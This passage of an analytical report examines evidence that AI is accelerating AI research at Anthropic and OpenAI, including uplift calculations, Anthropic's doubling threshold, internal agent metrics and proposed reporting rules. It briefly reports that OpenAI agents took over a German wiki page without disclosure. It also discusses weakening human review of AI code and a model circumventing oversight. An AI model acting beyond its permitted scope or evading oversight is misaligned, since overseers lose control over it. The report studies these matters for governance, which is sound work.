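| 67% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 10 |

Cotra's ranges of two to three for algorithms and four to nine for labour correspond to a labour weight of w = 0.5. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 slightly lowers the labour figures. A weight of 0.3, which would mean that research depends mainly on compute, greatly raises them.

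AI may not have doubled the rate of progress by itself. If it accounts for 80% of a doubling, it made progress 1.8 times as fast. With algorithms supplying two-thirds of past growth, algorithms would then have to improve 2.2 times as fast, and the uplift at w = 0.5 would be 4.8 instead of 6.3. If AI made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the uplift would be about 2.6.

The share of growth that came from algorithms is also uncertain. Kaplan later said that algorithmic progress had dominated, which suggests that the share was well above half and that the uplift was therefore towards the lower end of Cotra's range.

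Squaring the speed-up in algorithms makes an even larger difference. Squaring assumes that the compute for experiments grew no faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic increased that compute in step with its researchers' productivity, the two weights add up to one and the uplift equals the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra's range of four to nine would then become two to three. That would agree with the uplift of more than two that Kwa inferred from merged code, though Kwa's figure describes the spring and METR's describes October.

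The Cobb-Douglas form could also be wrong, because each idea may need a nearly fixed amount of compute. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against this view, because progress sped up without hitting a compute limit. That conclusion holds only if the speed-up came from labour rather than from compute for experiments.

Cotra's last step raises the required uplift from between four and nine to about ten, on the idea that discoveries get harder to find. Suppose that research input (labour and compute combined) had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. If they now improve 2.5 times as fast, input has to double about every five months. After three months it must be 1.54 times its starting level, but ordinary growth in staff and compute has raised it to only 1.19 times that level. Uplift has to make up the difference, so with w = 0.5 the required uplift rises from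 6.3 to about 10.5.

The same arithmetic gives an uplift of 50 after a full year. That is hard to believe, so either progress reached the doubled rate only recently, or discoveries get harder to find more slowly than assumed, or researchers had help from more compute. Davidson's point that reinforcement learning made progress easier also weakens this step.

Cotra noted that her figure was close to the average of about 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal Slack polls. Staff voted in those polls with emoji reactions, and METR regarded the results as very loose evidence. The same doubling of progress is compatible with an uplift below 3 or above 10, so readers can't infer much about uplift from the assessment unless Anthropic also discloses how much compute it uses for experiments.

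### Well-specified tasks and other work

METR's estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considered the link between these benchmarks and broader ability uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

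In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the index with the work that AI does inside companies. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because the horizons in both periods would be wrong by the same factor. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. If the same is true at Anthropic, progress on real work has sped up less than the AECI has.

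*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to question METR's conclusion more directly. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its research should be speeding up too. Its researchers use far more AI and produce far more code than before, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. That would be surprising if AI had made research much faster, but it might also mean that OpenAI's researchers are short of compute. They could still make faster progress by choosing better experiments, and Anthropic may have more compute per researcher. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about applying METR's result to the whole industry, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic itself.

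### A factor of two as a rule

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress. In Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the company compares its progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling and AI is plausibly the cause.

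A threshold of this kind can give a warning before AI systems can do all of the research. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

In August Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. According to Brinsa, however, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

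METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators from the private figures. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

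No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. On the AECI, where the old rate was about 15 points a year, the difference is less than half a point a year. METR's confidence interval extends well above and below 2, and its alternative analyses extend further. The reference rate is also open to interpretation. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, the same progress in 2026 gives a smaller ratio.

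The attribution condition is just as open to interpretation. If AI has to double progress by itself and accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress must reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet the threshold. If AI accounts for 44%, Tadepalli's figure, total progress must reach almost 3.3 times the old rate. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, a doubling of total progress is enough. Cotra used this looser reading and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

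In its securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones.

Counting expected progress lets a company recognize acceleration sooner. If it had to wait for proof from saturated benchmarks, its employees would already have been using the faster-improving models for months. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw. Anthropic therefore largely decided for itself both to declare the threshold met and to say in August that it had not been met.

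A company that faces obligations if its acceleration estimate exceeds two has a reason to choose the scale, reference period and attribution rule that keep the estimate below two. A company about to sell shares has mixed incentives, because faster research may attract investors but failing to disclose a known risk can lead to lawsuits. None of this shows that Anthropic chose its August wording to avoid the threshold, and it openly acknowledged the uncertainty in its private report. The company could limit such choices by fixing the index, the reference period and the list of eligible models before it knows the result.

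METR also has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies, because it can do this work only if they give it access. It acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version, which would let someone who doesn't need the company's goodwill check METR's judgement.

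## OpenAI's internal work records and proposed reporting metrics

METR had to work inside Anthropic to see records of its research, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published some of its own records in *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives figures for how much its research staff use coding agents, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

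### What OpenAI counted

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, and that the figure includes agents running at the same time and subagents started by other agents.

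Running time is a poor measure of work. If it includes waiting, one agent that watches a training run around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day, even if nothing goes wrong. A new model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the number of agent-workdays. Agents' 76% share of workdays (3.1 of every 4.1) also doesn't mean that AI does 76% of the research.

The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computation a day, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure. At the start of the year the median researcher's use had been modest. These figures measure cost, not benefit, and staff who don't pay the bill can use agents for work worth much less than $600. Price changes also affect the trend.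 If the price of a token (the unit of text a model reads or writes) halved and researchers used three times as many, spending would rise by only 50%.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than in any other month since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown significantly. If compute doubles and the average experiment stays the same size, researchers can run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. They can also run more by making each one smaller. A monthly record can occur even when growth is very slow, so Grendel1209 could still describe the number of experiments per researcher as nearly level.

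Researchers also asked other people for help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance declined at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Better documentation or more experienced staff could have had the same effect, and people may have moved their questions to private messages, although OpenAI knows of no shift to another support channel run by people. This decline is perhaps the most convincing of OpenAI's indicators, because nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate it and a separate record shows that agents' output on technical help rose notably over the same months. However, it covers only a small part of research and doesn't show whether the agents' answers were as good as a colleague's.

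OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers may have intervened in some cases because they changed their minds, which would make the agents look more dependent on people than they are. A falling intervention rate would also be ambiguous, because agents might have improved or people might have stopped paying attention.

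The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 15 clearly fail and 25 are uncertain, the reported rate is 60/75, or 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

### Epoch AI's classification of research work

These totals don't show which parts of research the agents do, so OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 US jobs, and economists often use it to study automation. The O\*NET job closest to AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

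Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six categories:

- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: develop research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: write code and create datasets.
- Run: carry out training and evaluations, and operate the hardware and the finished models.
- Analyse: interpret experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate: share findings, feedback and decisions.

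Epoch AI split a task in two when it expected AI to automate the parts at very different times. It then rated the current automation of each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists but a person leads most of the work. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI systems may eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of current human tasks would miss.

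OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens agents produced.

Planning's small share of tokens may not mean that AI does little planning, because tokens measure the length of the output and not its importance. AI researchers told Epoch AI in interviews that forming hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, and that both are crucial. A person's planning would also be a small fraction of everything that person typed. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens recommending an experiment and then 999,000 tokens of code to carry it out, planning is 0.1% of its output even though the agent made the whole plan. Estimating how much of the planning AI does, rather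 than how much of AI's output is planning, would require a record of who made each decision. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence about planning than the token count.

Anthropic has used Epoch AI's scale to rate its own R&D work. It put the share of work in which Claude "leads" (level 4) at 26% for August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the share at level 3 or above was over 90%. The company could therefore describe the same work as about one-quarter or more than nine-tenths automated, depending on which level it used as the threshold.

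If every task has equal weight, the share of tasks that AI leads also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, the share is 25%. If someone replaces one of those 15 with ten narrower tasks, AI leads 24 of 69, or 35%, although the work has not changed. Weighting tasks by the time people spent on them before AI would avoid this problem, but companies would need old time records.

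### Anthropic's tests of success and judgement

Anthropic reported in its June essay that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems in real sessions with Anthropic staff reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

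OpenAI's success rate includes tasks in which a person stepped in and Anthropic's does not, so the two figures are not comparable. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks unaided and 45 after a person corrects it, and fails at the other 15, its success rate is 40% by Anthropic's definition and 85% by OpenAI's.

Both measures also depend on which tasks people delegate. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder problems, which lowers the success rate. They may also learn to avoid the problems on which agents fail, which raises the rate. Sorting tasks by difficulty removes only part of this effect. Using Claude to judge Claude may add another bias, which Anthropic could check for by having people review a random sample of sessions.

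Deciding what to do next requires more judgement than completing a task. Anthropic tested Claude's suggestions for the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The share of suggestions that were better than the researcher's choice rose from 51% with Opus 4.5 to 64% with Mythos Preview. Because the sample is small, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

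Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases, so it evidently didn't favour AI suggestions regardless of their merit.

The two results can give a rough idea of performance on ordinary work. If a fraction q of all decisions are wrong turns and the rest are strong, and if both percentages apply to Mythos Preview, then

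share of decisions on which the model does better = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one decision in ten is a wrong turn, the model does better 24% of the time. It would do better more than half the time only if at least 68% of decisions were wrong turns. Most real decisions are presumably somewhere between the two kinds, and Anthropic has not published how common each is. The judge also knew how the researcher's path had turned out but could only guess how the model's would have.

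### The metrics proposed by GovAI

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own metrics. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research organisation, proposed 14 metrics that all companies could track. Some concern safety and human oversight, while the five in the table use a company's own records to show how far automation has gone. The last column gives the proposal's estimate of how sensitive the information would be.

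| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | More time spent directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Funding or the job market | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | A larger share for internal agents | Changes in customer demand | High |
| Capital share | A larger share of spending on compute | Bigger training runs | Moderate |
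| Permissions | More actions without human approval | Written rules that differ from practice | Moderate to high |

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would run software that classifies what is on their screens, for example as writing code, designing an experiment or reviewing AI output. Kwa had to guess the share of time spent on coding when estimating uplift from merged code, and this software would have measured it. It would not record thinking done away from the screen or show whether an hour of checking AI output is more tiring than an hour of writing code. Many employees would also object to it on privacy grounds.

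Headcount is easy to count, and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. But automation can push it in either direction. Suppose that AI doubles what each of a company's 100 researchers can do, and that the company's compute is fixed. If every idea needs a set amount of compute and the company was already using all of it, 50 researchers are now enough. With the Cobb-Douglas function and Greenblatt's weights, each additional researcher instead becomes more valuable. If salaries and the value of research stay the same, the company should then hire until it has

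100 × 2^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 233 researchers

The same improvement in AI could therefore halve the research staff or more than double it. Chan and colleagues expect that headcount may stay high or even rise as long as some essential task still needs people. They also suggest tracking how much researchers' performance varies, since AI may widen the gap between those who use it well and those who don't. The difference between $600 and $7,000 a day at OpenAI shows that AI use varies widely, but heavy users are not necessarily the best researchers.

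A record of compute would show how much goes to training, experiments, internal agents and outside customers. Chan and colleagues propose comparing internal agents' compute use with customers', because a growing company uses more of everything. If internal agents' use doubles from 5 units to 10 while customers' use doubles from 50 to 100, the ratio stays at 10%. But the ratio can mislead, because it would fall if customers' use tripled instead, even though researchers were using agents twice as much.

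Security restrictions can also shift compute between models. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A breakdown by model would have shown a large change unrelated to automation, even though total compute barely changed.

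Permissions define what AI systems may do and what human approval they need, for example to change production code, start a training run or deploy a model. They are easy to document, but they don't measure what share of the work AI systems do. An agent that needs approval for every change may still write all of the code, and the approval may be a formality.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects. For code changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate. For changes with detected AI use, they fell to 36% of that rate. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but if AI code is wordier, the same number of comments on each change would also produce fewer comments per line.

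### Capital share

Capital share is the simplest of the proposed metrics to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

The idea is that companies spend more on compute relative to salaries when AI takes over work. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show why the result can be badly misleading.

| What the company does | Staff | Compute | Other | Capital share |
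|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 500 | 100 | 50% |
| Doubles its compute and automates nothing | 400 | 1,000 | 100 | 67% |
| Replaces a quarter of its staff with AI that costs 100 to run | 300 | 600 | 100 | 60% |
| Makes its researchers more productive with AI and doubles every budget | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 50% |
| Buys the same compute after prices fall by 40% | 400 | 300 | 100 | 38% |

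The company that automated nothing has a larger increase than the one that replaced a quarter of its staff. The company that used AI to expand shows no change.

AI companies' budgets are growing much faster than in this example. The figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 90-fold since 2023. If its compute for R&D grew at a similar rate, the capital share would have risen unless staff costs grew nearly as fast.

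Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend combining capital share with records of how a company uses its compute. If all of the extra $500 million in the second row went to training runs, spending on internal agents would not change. A narrower ratio of spending on internal agents to spending on research staff would therefore avoid the largest false alarm. It would still change with the price of compute, and it would count an agent's wasted hours as automation.

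### CSET's indicators

Two months before the GovAI proposal, Toner and colleagues published a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It sorts indicators into three groups: measures of general AI capability, benchmarks of AI research skills, and signs of how automation is progressing inside companies. Outsiders with access to a model can measure the first two, but they depend on the companies for the third. GovAI's list overlaps with CSET's but covers budgets, permissions and human oversight in more detail.

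The two reports also define automation differently. In the CSET report, Toner and colleagues use the term for any use of AI that accelerates the research, even if people still do every task, and they include the design and manufacture of better AI hardware. In the GovAI report, Chan and colleagues mean the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process. A tool that helped a researcher think faster without doing any of the work would clearly count under CSET's definition but might not under GovAI's.

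Even with better data, both lists would tend to show automation only after it has happened, as Chan and colleagues note about most of their metrics. Amdahl's law also implies that automating the last human bottleneck could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. METR (2026) similarly notes that measures of AI progress can show acceleration only once the new capabilities exist in a model.

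### What companies choose to publish

Toner and colleagues say public evidence on automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies can bias these releases by choosing which accurate numbers to publish. Suppose a company tracks eight indicators with no real trend, each equally likely to rise or fall by chance. About four will rise, and if the company publishes only those, outsiders will see only signs of rapid automation. METR has observed this kind of bias in reports of AI's contributions to research, which tend to describe successes.

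To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the high rate of intervention and the small amount of planning, and warned that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with its metrics. But OpenAI chose the metrics and the starting dates, and people can repeat a favourable number without its caveats. In an essay for business customers that month, OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of how more capable AI makes more work worth doing. Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose which problems to report. Fortune (2026) reported that, a few days before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

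The information companies release most willingly tends to be the least useful. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low in sensitivity, and companies already publish both. They rate compute use as highly sensitive because it reveals what resources a company has and how productively it uses them. They therefore propose that companies report some metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. A total would not show whether one company was far ahead, so governments would still need each company's figures.

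Outside auditors could check a published metric by recalculating it from the original logs. For the 3.1 figure, they would need to know which agents OpenAI counted and whether those agents were working or waiting. For success rates, they could have people judge a random sample of sessions, including some with uncertain outcomes. They would also need to see the indicators that the company tracked but did not publish. Companies could make selective reporting harder by committing to a fixed list of indicators and publishing all of them each quarter, including any that had stopped rising.

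### Reporting duties

Existing laws require companies to disclose some of their safety practices, but Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that early laws did not focus on indicators of automation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. Chan and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company can do that without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI. OpenAI says its published governance framework meets the baseline requirements of the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act also requires some disclosure of training compute.

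Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

OpenAI wants a federal law that explicitly covers automation. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that companies publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Companies would also share related measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced models. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements, and an independent auditor would review each large company's compliance every year. In September, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies should have to track this progress publicly.

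The details could weaken such a duty considerably. The blueprint lets companies redact from their public reports any trade secrets and proprietary information, which could include how they use their compute. It asks CAISI to develop the indicators, but each company could pick its own until CAISI does. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so a weak federal rule could replace stronger state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for listing obligations that must be met in sequence without stating what each one depends on. For example, an auditor cannot check a company's measurements against a common standard until someone has written one.

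Requiring companies to report these work metrics also doesn't settle what should happen when one gets too high, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed levels that would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress concerns the pace of research, not how much of it people still do or understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly by having independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that research. If staff would fail on one piece of work in ten, 22 such audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. No AI company has tried these audits yet.
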